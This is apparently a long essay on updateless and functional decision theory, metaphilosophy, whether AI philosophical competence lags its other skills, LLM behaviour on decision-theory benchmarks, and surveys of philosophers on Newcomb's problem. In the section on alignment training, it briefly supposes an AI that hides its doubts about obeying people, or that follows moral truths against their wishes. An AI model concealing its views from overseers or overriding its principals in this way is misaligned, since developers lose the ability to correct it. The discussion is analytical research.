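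This was one of UDT's early attractions, but Dai is no longer sure that it solves the problem. He knows of no good argument that the approach is wrong. But he thinks somebody still has to show either which preferences are right or that there is no right answer, and he notes that people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems. One of his readers thought the puzzle had little to do with UDT, because people had already argued about such bets without it. Even if that is so, a follower of UDT can't choose in such a case until she decides whether to add or to average.

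### Agents who cannot read their own source code

The agent in Dai's original theory is an algorithm that can read its own source code, so whether its choice is linked to another agent's is a well-defined mathematical question, even if a hard one. People can't inspect themselves this way, and Dai asks how they should reason about these links.

A reader replied that people reason this way all the time. They tell each other to vote because democracy would collapse if nobody did, and not to litter because everything would be filthy if everyone did. On this view, a person can identify others who are likely to reason as she does, imagine what would happen if they all reached the same conclusion, and choose the conclusion with the best results. She needs to know something about how they came to think as they do, but doesn't need to see any code.

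People certainly reason like this, but UDT's advice depends on details that they can only guess at. Suppose that voting takes someone an hour, which she values at $20, and that each extra vote for her candidate is worth $1 to her. She should vote if her decision determines more than 20 votes, including her own, and stay at home if it determines fewer. Some of the people who agree with her will vote out of habit, and others because a friend asked them to. Nobody has a method for working out how many of the rest decide by the same reasoning as she does.

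### Kosoy's reply and Dai's answer

In her comments on Dai's post, Kosoy disputed that the problems were wide open. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and an agent looks for results it can guarantee under all of them. She thought all seven problems came down to two tasks. One was to make sense of a principle called monotonicity, which applies to her theory of agents as parts of the physical world. The other was to complete unpublished work on "infra-Bayesian haggling". She said this work showed that her agents reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

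Monotonicity seems to imply, roughly, that adding an experience to the world never makes it worse. To reconcile this with human values, one might have to say that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that when a person has several copies, only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy hopes to avoid this option, either by changing the mathematics or by accepting that humans are not agents of this kind.

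Discussing the three-player prisoner's dilemma, she argued that no theory can be best against every opponent. In a game of Chicken, any sensible agent will swerve if its opponent is a rock that always goes straight. If a single ideal theory settled every game, two agents following it would have to share the risk of giving way equally, perhaps by tossing a coin, so the rock would do better against one of them than they do against each other. Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, and that his puzzle was that an agent who already has one, CDT, would not want to exchange it for UDT.

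Kosoy then explained haggling in more detail. Each agent first demands its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demands. When a group of agents can guarantee what all its members are still asking for, they fix their strategies, and the others continue haggling. While writing this out, Kosoy realised that some of her earlier claims were wrong. Two agents that differ too much may both defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With more than two players, the outcome can be inefficient even if the game is symmetrical and the agents are identical. In Dai's three-player game, identical agents all cooperate, but if the agents differ, one or all of them may defect.

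The corrected account offers an answer to Dai's puzzle. A CDT agent could become a haggler that lowers its demands slowly, and keep defecting while the other two cooperate, so at least one kind of conversion would leave it no worse off. But the agent would be converting only to a version of the theory that lets it go on exploiting the others, which doesn't restore the argument that followers of CDT should want to become cooperative.

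Kosoy concluded more broadly that this research supports the intuition behind UDT and its advice in many particular cases, but not any of the existing attempts to formalize it. Dai was reluctant to become much more confident in UDT on the basis of such early work. In his experience, an approach to a philosophical question can seem close to a solution and then run into many new problems. Kosoy had just found mistakes in her own claims, which gives some support to his caution.

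He thought her account of the three-player game was plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said it would also need a way to choose the agents' priors, and he would find it unsatisfying if that choice were subjective. Kosoy answered that the choice is subjective. She said that agents with a given prior tend to do well in the worlds that prior makes likely, and that no prior does best in every world.

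## Whether intelligence brings competence in philosophy

Dai and Kosoy ended their exchange without agreeing on whether a satisfactory theory could leave the prior to subjective choice. Perhaps a far more intelligent reasoner, such as a future AI system, would settle such questions easily. That depends on whether philosophical competence, the ability to reach sound views on questions that have no agreed method or test, grows along with other kinds of intelligence. Some researchers expect it to lag behind, so that an AI could excel wherever someone can check its answers and still follow the wrong decision theory. The introductory article *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes an AI with bad assumptions about ethics, decision theory or infinity but enough practical intelligence to cause an existential disaster.

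### The argument for a competence gap

The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems become highly skilled in areas where training tells them which answers are right.
2. Decision theory offers no such feedback that is neutral between the theories.
3. Great skill in areas with feedback does not guarantee sound views in areas without it.

An AI could therefore excel at everything people can check and still hold a wrong decision theory. An anti-realist would deny that any decision theory is wrong, but could still worry that an AI will follow one that people would reject if they thought about it longer.

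Mathematics is the clearest example of how checking helps. In 2026 an AI system solved number 1196 in a well-known collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Specialists had already done a lot of work on the problem and its close relatives, and they could check the proof line by line instead of trusting the system. Suppose the same system argued for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist could agree that each step followed from the last and still reject the premise that an agent should count outcomes her act doesn't cause.

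Intelligence should still help with the mathematical part of decision theory. A stronger reasoner might have found the mistakes sooner in Kosoy's account of haggling, or worked out the best policy in games too complicated for people. The gap between intelligence and philosophical competence concerns what the agent should maximise.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was an early sign that feedback matters. It improved greatly on its predecessor in areas such as calculus and chemistry, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but much less in free-form writing. Models also learn from human writing and human graders, however, and have become reasonably good at philosophy that way. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates. But the skills they have learned are stating claims precisely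 and raising good objections, which philosophers of every school can recognise. They could get much better at both without getting closer to the right conclusion about Newcomb's problem.

What a program learns when it is trained on Newcomb's problem, with the money as its reward, depends on how the trainer sets up the predictor. So although such training is easy, it may not refute the second premise. A learning program usually tries an option at random now and then, to see whether it pays better than its current habit. The predictor might foresee even these random trials, with 99% accuracy, or it might foresee only the habit, but perfectly.

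| What the predictor foresees | Program's habit | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice | Either | $990,000 | $11,000 | Take one box |
| Only the habit | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Switch to both |
| Only the habit | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | Keep taking both |

In the second set-up, the program ends up with $1,000 a round when it could have had $1,000,000, although it always moved to the option that had paid more. A causal theorist can say that it learned the rational choice, while a supporter of FDT can say that the training taught it to make the wrong comparison. The feedback is real in both set-ups, but a trainer needs a view about decision theory to know which set-up trains the program correctly. The same difficulty prevents "winning" from being a neutral test. Letting the program rewrite itself doesn't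 remove the difficulty, since a program that follows CDT would turn itself into Son of CDT.

People disagree most about the third premise. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is itself a science, though not a natural one, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from each other. If he is right, systems that can do mathematics and physics should be able to do philosophy too. Dai thinks philosophy is a special case. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short program can express. Neither is complete, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy.

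Whether anything corrects a philosopher's mistakes matters more here than whether philosophy counts as a science. An AI that concluded that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon run into trouble, while one with a mistaken decision theory might not, especially if it rarely met a predictor. Ability can also be uneven within a single field. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time. The third premise is only that skill need not carry over, which is hard to deny, but it is much less clear how likely skill is to carry over.

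### Dai's case for studying metaphilosophy

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) describes how decision theory led Dai to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how people make progress on them. He began with science, asked what justified the scientific method, and found an elegant answer in probability theory. Puzzles about copying and forgetting then made him ask where probability comes from, which led him to decision theory. When that proved hard too, he asked what philosophers were doing when they tried to work out a decision theory. He estimates that at each of these steps, 90 to 99% of the people who had come as far as he had did not go on to the next.

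He also has a practical reason. An otherwise well-designed AI might have to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, or whether to modify itself. Such decisions involve problems like commitment races and the choice of a prior. The AI could ask its user, but the user may be no better at philosophy, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought. If people understood how philosophical progress works, they might be able to give the AI a method for making it. The introductory article calls such a system a "white-box metaphilosophical AI". Dai doesn't claim to be close to one, and says he is making little progress by himself.

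Dai describes the attitudes of four people he knows in AI safety. One expects the first advanced AI to make it possible to copy human minds onto computers quickly, and would leave philosophy to the copies. Another has an unpublished idea, is fairly sure it will work, and is too busy to discuss it. The other two take the problem seriously but work mainly on something else. He concludes that humanity is far from having the problem under control.

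One reader, who was building a company, objected that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He thought good philosophy should make people more capable, and that running an institution would make him less confused than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way. The reader answered that building the company had taught him about his own values and how he made decisions, and compared it to physicists building particle accelerators to test their ideas.

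He is probably right that practical work exposes careless thinking. It might well show someone that she overestimates how closely other people's choices are linked to hers, which affects how often FDT's advice would differ from CDT's. But running a company can't show a founder whether she should have paid Omega after the coin landed tails, because she could know exactly what each choice would have cost and still have to decide whether paying was rational.

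In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the most advanced systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The interview also covered whether a good future requires philosophers to converge, or only well-designed institutions. Institutions that prevented hasty, irreversible decisions would limit the damage from a wrong decision theory even if nobody ever found the right one, though somebody would still have to judge which decisions were hasty.

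### Views that decide what counts as a mistake

The reader who was building a company also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai has considered this possibility too. Another reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* concluded that it would make the problem more urgent, because if there are no right answers for more capable systems to find, people need to decide which approaches they endorse before handing the questions over.

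The idea of a wisdom concept makes this argument more precise. People's views about a wisdom concept help determine whether a decision counts as a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can clearly verify those views. Examples include decision theory, the choice of a prior, anthropic reasoning and metaphilosophy.

Suppose an AI has often faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and now reviews its record to train a successor. If it follows CDT, it will count every occasion when it left the $1,000 behind as an error. If it follows UDT, it will count every occasion when it took the $1,000 from beside a full box as an error. Even if both systems had perfect memories and agreed about how much money they received, they would teach their successors opposite lessons. More intelligence would make each review more thorough without changing what the system counted as an error. Neither system could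 defend its standard by citing its past successes, because that standard determines what counts as a success.

Even a rule that sounds open-minded can preserve an AI's starting views. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. To apply this rule, it has to define "maximally wise", and its definition might include its current principles for choosing a prior. If it later concludes that rational agents don't need priors at all, the commitment still requires it to follow the old principles. Macé and colleagues' open-minded agent has a way to revise its prior, but this AI would also need a way to revise its standards for judging revisions.

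An AI that truly tries to do what its developers want may still not share their attitudes to questions about priors or commitments. Developers mostly learn whether it completes its tasks and avoids harming people, and it could do both while holding very different views on these questions. They could instead leave the questions to copies of human minds, if these ever become possible, but somebody would still have to choose which humans to copy and protect the copies from pressures that could distort their thinking.

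This matters more the sooner AI systems make decisions that nobody can undo. If an AI puts off such decisions, people have time to notice that its standards differ from theirs. Commitment races are a particular worry because they reward agents for binding themselves early.

### Whether alignment training distorts philosophical reasoning

Developers might also make AI systems worse at philosophy by trying to make them safe. Philosophers disagree about the nature of values, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might be obliged to follow them where people are mistaken. If an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after ideal reflection, an AI's real values might differ from its users'. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously can't be certain that it should always do what people want.

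Suppose training rewards certainty on this point. The AI might become confident that there are no moral truths, because that view fits most easily with unconditional service. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Training would then select philosophical views for their effect on the AI's behaviour, regardless of the arguments for them.

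Something similar could happen with decision theory. FDT recommends accepting a terrible loss in Bomb to keep to a policy, and it also recommends refusing blackmail. Developers would probably discourage an AI from doing the first, but they might encourage the second. The AI could then give firm answers in both cases without having any principle that justified treating them differently.

Developers might avoid the conflict by giving these jobs to different systems. One system could research philosophical questions without goals of its own, another could use the results on behalf of people, and others could just follow instructions. Developers could also train an AI to respect people's wishes while openly doubting that those wishes are right, much as an official can carry out a policy she disagrees with. The argument gives a reason to expect some distortion, but it doesn't show how large the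 distortion would be or that these arrangements could not prevent it.

### Knowledge without selection for it

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI and philosophy. He gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if they fell short, they would probably get closer than humans. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so any progress they made might be quick.

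His main evidence is that people already know things nobody can check. They know that stars go on existing after they have moved beyond the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution produced a general ability to reason, which turned out to work for philosophy too, even though it didn't select people for true beliefs about such things or for right answers to Newcomb's problem. Developers can aim for philosophical competence directly, so he expects AI systems to do better.

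He argues that even if people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes, this can't explain knowledge of whether God exists or of the nature of time. He also thinks AI systems should find any truths that do depend on human attitudes easier to discover, because one can check what people would care about in other circumstances.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI could never know which decision theory is right because nobody can test the theories. But his most convincing examples are unlike decision theory. Nearly everyone rejects the leprechaun, and an ordinary preference for simple explanations is enough to rule him out. His harder examples include the view that heads has probability one third in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle closely related to the one about the coin and the copied agent. People who understand Sleeping Beauty well still disagree about it,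 so the examples give much less reason to expect general intelligence to settle a dispute of this kind.

Bentham's Bulldog himself says it isn't obvious whether general superintelligence would include exceptional ability in philosophy. Reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that started from mistaken premises would remain mistaken. For example, if two AIs reasoned perfectly but one started out certain of Guaranteed Payoffs and the other of self-endorsement, the first would reject FDT and the second would reject CDT. More reasoning would make them agree only if it led one of them to doubt its principle.

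### Using each generation of models to grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes ways to improve AI philosophy deliberately. One starts from the observation that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. It would work like this:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the graders.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
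3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

He would also look for agreement between different models, and trust the conclusions on which they converged.

This works only if a high grade indicates progress toward the truth at every stage. If each generation has a 95% chance of preserving that connection, the chance that it lasts ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance that it lasts twenty is about 36%. Training several lines of models would help catch mistakes that arise in only one line, but not mistakes that all of them inherited from the same human philosophers.

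Recognising good philosophy might also become as hard as producing it. In chess, checking that a move is best can be as hard as finding it, because both require looking through the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. Checking an argument may be similar if the argument is sound only when it survives every objection. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed the danger that people would reject moral reasoning because its results looked weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

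FDT would be difficult for the graders to assess. It recommends taking Left in Bomb, which looks weird to most people. If graders penalise weird conclusions, they may reject FDT even if it is true. If they ignore weirdness, they give up one of the main reasons people have for rejecting false theories.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, in which case grading would never lead them to agree. This seems quite possible in decision theory too. Supporters of CDT and FDT can each admire a brilliant defence of the other theory without accepting it, so grading by skill alone might just produce better advocates for both.

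### Choosing methods on questions that have answers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, proposed the plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train many superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions would differ in how they weighed intuitions about particular cases against general principles, and simplicity against fitting the data. The developers would find out which constitutions did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful systems about philosophy.

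This plan relies less on graders' judgement, because a constitution that favoured ingenious but false ideas would presumably lead to poor forecasts. It looks especially useful for questions that have factual answers nobody can yet reach. Developers could practise for these by hiding an answer they already know and seeing which systems can work it out.

Decision theory may be different. Two constitutions could make the same predictions about everything and differ only in that one includes Guaranteed Payoffs and the other includes self-endorsement. Both would predict that the driver will probably leave behind a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay, and that once a hitchhiker is in the city, paying will cost her $1,000. They would therefore score the same on any number of forecasts, even though one implies she should keep the money and the other implies she should pay.

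The plan could still help indirectly. If the most accurate systems consistently gave little weight to intuitions about bizarre cases, that would be some reason to rely less on Bomb. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that checkable and uncheckable questions might require different ways of reasoning, and that good starting intuitions might matter more than good methods. He hopes that superintelligent systems would have better intuitions because they would lack the usual human biases, and he suggests combining the views of several successful systems. But trusting these systems on uncheckable questions because they did well on checkable ones would still require an assumption that no test result could confirm.

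### What language models choose

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, already answer questions about decision theory. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a dataset with two kinds of these questions. Capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have answers that all decision theorists should accept. Decision theorists disagree about attitude questions, such as whether to take one box or two. A model can therefore answer capability questions correctly without favouring any particular theory.

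Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

This trend doesn't favour EDT over FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to almost every question in the dataset. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for models that take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the lesion problem, as FDT recommends. The dataset has very few problems like the smoking lesion, since defenders of EDT can use the tickle defence to argue that their theory recommends smoking too.

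Opus 4.7's departures from EDT don't suggest a hidden preference for FDT either. Leaving aside questions that also test something else, there were 17 on which it didn't consistently give EDT's answer. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these, and they disagree because of updatelessness on only two. On one of the 13, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which both theories reject if one accepts the tickle defence.

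Answers to some attitude questions are also hard to interpret. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but it may mean only that the assistant had no duty to mention it.

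Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar it was to the other player, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%.

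Of the other three, GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, even at 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision, as a causal theorist would.

The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the cooperating models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It often found the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike, and hardly ever found concern for the players' total welfare.

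Kundu and colleagues also describe what a stable outcome would be for players who reason in this way. Let b be the probability that if one player changed its strategy, the other would change in the same way. With the payoffs from Dai's three-agent example, a player gets 3 if both cooperate. If it considers defecting, it expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

so cooperation is stable if b is at least 0.5. If both are defecting, a player gets 1 and expects 3b from switching to cooperation, so defection is stable if b is at most one third. When b is 0, the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the players act as exact copies and must choose the best strategy they can share.

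If CDT is right, a model that does this calculation perfectly is still making a mistake, because b shouldn't affect the choice. Details that shouldn't matter under either theory also easily influenced the models. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues described the same measure in terms of differences instead of similarities. These results don't look like the consistent application of any decision theory, though several of the nine models were smaller ones, and stronger models might be steadier.

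If stronger models do become more consistent and nearly all of them come to favour EDT or FDT, one explanation would be that they understand the problems better. But they may also have learned the preference from their training text, which could include many arguments for taking one box, or from developers who reward cooperative answers. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on much the same text don't reach their views independently.

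A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that stronger models would move away from CDT if CDT is wrong, and a 60% chance that they would do so even if it is right, because of how people train them. Somebody who started out undecided should then raise her probability that CDT is wrong from 50% to

0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

The figures are only illustrative. The shift would be better evidence if it also appeared in models whose training text contained no decision theory and whose developers had not rewarded cooperation. A new argument from one of these models that persuaded people who had spent their careers defending CDT would be better still, because they could examine the argument for themselves.

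## What the opinions of experts and of a small community are worth

Academic decision theorists mostly reject FDT or ignore it, while many people on LessWrong take both FDT and UDT seriously. For someone who can't settle the arguments herself, how much either group's opinion should count depends partly on how its members came to hold it. People who learned decision theory from the same teachers or the same website don't reach their views independently, and neither do language models trained on much the same text.

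### Surveys on Newcomb's problem

Two large surveys of professional philosophers included a question about Newcomb's problem, but neither included one about FDT or UDT. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the results of the first, the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. It was sent to 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 completed it. About 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The other 47% include people who were undecided, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

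In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers ran a second survey with a wider group of philosophers, and 1,785 took part. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official results page, excludes from its percentages the 714 who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with the problem. Of the remaining 1,071, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary by someone who favours one box, reports that decision theorists prefer two boxes by a much wider margin.

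| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Respondents familiar with the problem, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Decision theorists in departments like those of 2009, 2020 | 22 | 23% | 73% |

The percentages in the first row are lower partly because they include people who gave no answer. Among philosophers who chose a side, about 60% chose two boxes in 2009 and 56% in 2020, compared with 78% of the decision theorists in 2020. In a like-for-like comparison, two boxes became more popular among decision theorists between the surveys, but there were only 31 of them in 2009 and 22 in 2020, when one person's answer shifts the result by 4.5 percentage points.

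These figures limit how many of the decision theorists surveyed could have accepted FDT in 2020. FDT recommends one box if the predictor models the agent's reasoning, so a specialist who favours two boxes probably doesn't accept it. About ten of the 48 favoured one box, but they may have accepted EDT instead, which also recommends one box. Some respondents may never have heard of FDT, so the survey doesn't show that specialists considered it and rejected it.

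Among the other fields the commentary compares, only specialists in aesthetics and in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box over two. The commentary offers a low-confidence guess that people in these fields have absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy and so answer more like the public. But one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by only one among 14 aestheticians and by two among 17 specialists in ancient philosophy, so these leads may be due to chance.

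### Polls outside philosophy departments

*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reviews all the polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. Outside professional philosophy, most polls leaned towards one box, and those with the most respondents came closest to an even split. Two were annual surveys of LessWrong's readers, and very large majorities in both favoured one box. Some similar groups answered in much the same way. The post leaves open whether LessWrong had influenced these groups or whether people of this kind prefer one box anyway.

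Philosophy students also differ from faculty. Bourget and Chalmers let anyone take the 2009 survey but analysed the invited faculty separately. Of 217 philosophy undergraduates who answered, 18% favoured one box, 16% favoured two, and the rest chose neither. The faculty favoured two boxes by ten percentage points. Perhaps students who learn more about the problem come to see that taking both boxes is right, or perhaps students who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become philosophers. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't separate these explanations.

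Answers to public polls may also reflect how far people trust the predictor rather than which decision theory they accept. One reader of the post said that he would take one box unless he thought he could fool Omega, and he suspected that many people interpret the question this way. Another reader replied that academic decision theorists understand that the agent can't fool the predictor, and most of them still take both boxes. The specialists' answers are therefore better evidence about how people judge the actual problem, even though there are far fewer specialists.

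### What the journals did

Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, and later published most of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. But the paper had already gone through one round of revisions and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He found their decision understandable, but thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds.

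Schwarz accepted that the paper made a significant point, but he recommended changes because of problems with its clarity, its arguments and its use of earlier work. He did not object just because he disagreed, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either. The paper didn't mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, although both closely resemble FDT and respond to similar cases. It also criticised CDT while ignoring nearly all the detailed versions that philosophers have developed.

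Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem of Joyce's to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic requirements on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz replied that Joyce assumes an act takes place under the supposition used to evaluate it. FDT can violate this assumption in the blackmail case. If FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably never make his demand, so the agent would have nothing to refuse.

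A supporter might suspect that the journal turned away two outsiders. Schwarz denies this, and points out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. At such rates, a rejection is very weak evidence about whether a theory is true. Suppose that a journal would accept 6% of papers defending a true theory and 4% of papers defending a false one. Someone who started out undecided should lower her probability that the theory is true from 50% to

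0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.96) ≈ 49.5%

An acceptance would raise it to 60%. These figures are invented, but a real difference of this size would be hard to notice.

Soon afterwards, in May 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* did publish *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a new theory that handles counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. This is good evidence that academic journals were willing to consider the idea, but not that the referees accepted it. Even one of the paper's two authors apparently doesn't accept FDT.

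### Who counts as an expert

In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog claimed that the number of academic decision theorists who hold FDT is "literally zero". He had first allowed for one, Ben Levinstein, but corrected this because Levinstein doesn't hold the theory. Levinstein has argued for FDT in print, which could lead readers to assume that he believes it.

The claim may well be true, but it comes from one person's knowledge of the field, and philosophers are often wrong about what their colleagues think. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results of their 2009 survey, the predictions were quite inaccurate, and the profession as a whole badly misjudged how popular several important views were. An academic could also accept FDT without writing about it.

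One reader replied that the claim depends on counting only people who publish in academic journals. He said the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work in industry, such as at AI companies or independent research organisations, and many of them accept some version of FDT. It's reasonable not to treat a university post as the mark of expertise, since Dai, Demski and Kosoy know more about the details of updateless theories than most professors do. But the reader gave no names or figures. AI companies and safety organisations also recruit from the community that developed FDT, so its popularity there may partly reflect who they hire.

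The count also depends on how broadly one defines the theory. A few academics have defended views that share FDT's most disputed recommendations but not its account of logical dependence. *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Greene's proposal to judge decision theories by how well they bring about what is valuable. Applied to dispositions, this "success-first" approach leads to taking one box even when both are transparent. Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham had also tried to connect rationality more closely with success. So academic opinion is more favourable to the idea behind FDT than to FDT itself.

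### Ten opinions or one

Suppose that someone thinks a theory is equally likely to be true or false, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that ten people accept it, each of whom was twice as likely to do so if the theory is true as if it is false. If they made up their minds independently, each opinion doubles the odds:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

The odds are now 1,024 to 1, so she should be about 99.9% confident. But if nine of the ten copied the first, they would have agreed with that person whether or not the theory was true. Their opinions add no evidence, so the odds are only 2 to 1, and she should be about 67% confident.

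Most communities fall somewhere in between. Suppose that people who think for themselves accept the theory 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A founder accepts it, and each follower copies the founder with probability c and otherwise thinks independently. Each follower who agrees then multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.3)

With nine followers who all agree with the founder, the results are

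| How often followers copy the founder | Odds that the theory is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Half the time | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| Nine times in ten | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Always | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Even followers who think for themselves half the time add much less than their number suggests.

LessWrong's enthusiasm for these theories is probably fairly weak evidence that they are correct. Yudkowsky, who co-authored FDT, started the site, and Nesov and Dai published their ideas there. Many readers learned about Newcomb's problem there, often from the same posts that argued for taking one box. The people who worked on the technical details are more independent. Dai, Demski and Kosoy have publicly disagreed with one another and found mistakes in their own claims, so their agreement is stronger evidence than that of a hundred readers who learned about UDT from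 them.

If LessWrong attracts people who already favoured taking one box, its readers may not have copied that view from anyone. But a large majority for one-boxing there would still be weak evidence for it, because people who disagree may not join. Similarly, a survey of a chess club would not show that most people enjoy chess, even if each member came to enjoy it independently.

Academics share influences too. They read the same classic papers, learn from a fairly small number of specialists, and depend on one another's judgement to publish and find jobs. People's existing views can also affect which field they choose. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, the strongest correlation between a view and a specialisation was between belief in God and philosophy of religion. Specialists in that field may have found good arguments for God, but many were probably believers before they chose it. Philosophers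 also rarely change their minds. Among people who answered both PhilPapers surveys, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points of support.

However, academic decision theorists have stronger incentives to disagree with each other than LessWrong's readers do. A philosopher can build a career on showing that a widely held view is wrong, and Arif Ahmed has defended EDT for years in a field where most people favour two boxes. About a fifth of specialists favour one box, which suggests that their training doesn't determine their answer. The specialists' opinions about Newcomb's problem are therefore probably more independent than those of LessWrong's readers.

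This is less true of their opinions about FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill wrote that academic decision theorists had said little about it in public, and the one exception he linked to was a critical commentary. Philosophers who reject FDT after reading only his essay or Schwarz's are partly repeating the opinion they read.

Suppose that ten supporters of FDT amount to one independent opinion and ten academic opponents amount to three, and that each independent opinion changes the odds by a factor of two. Someone who started out undecided would then have odds of

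2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼

or a 20% probability that FDT is true. If she simply counted ten people on each side, she would remain at 50%. If the academics also amounted to only one independent opinion, 50% would be right after all. So the answer depends heavily on how many independent opinions each group contains, and nobody has measured that.

The factor of two is also a guess. Bourget and Chalmers consider whether philosophers' views are evidence of what is true, as scientists' views on evolution are, but decline to endorse the idea because philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do. They also found that specialists often disagree with other philosophers, but left open whether specialists are more likely to be right. If each opinion were only 1.1 times as likely when the theory is true as when it is false, ten independent opinions would raise even odds only to about 2.6 to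 1.

### Whether to defer to academics

Bentham's Bulldog argues that supporters of FDT should be worried because nearly all the relevant experts reject it. He says many people who know little about decision theory find something like FDT attractive, but people who have studied the subject at length do not. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that experts are usually wrong when they avoid engaging with a challenge and call it "problematic", but usually right when they say it is incorrect and write papers explaining why.

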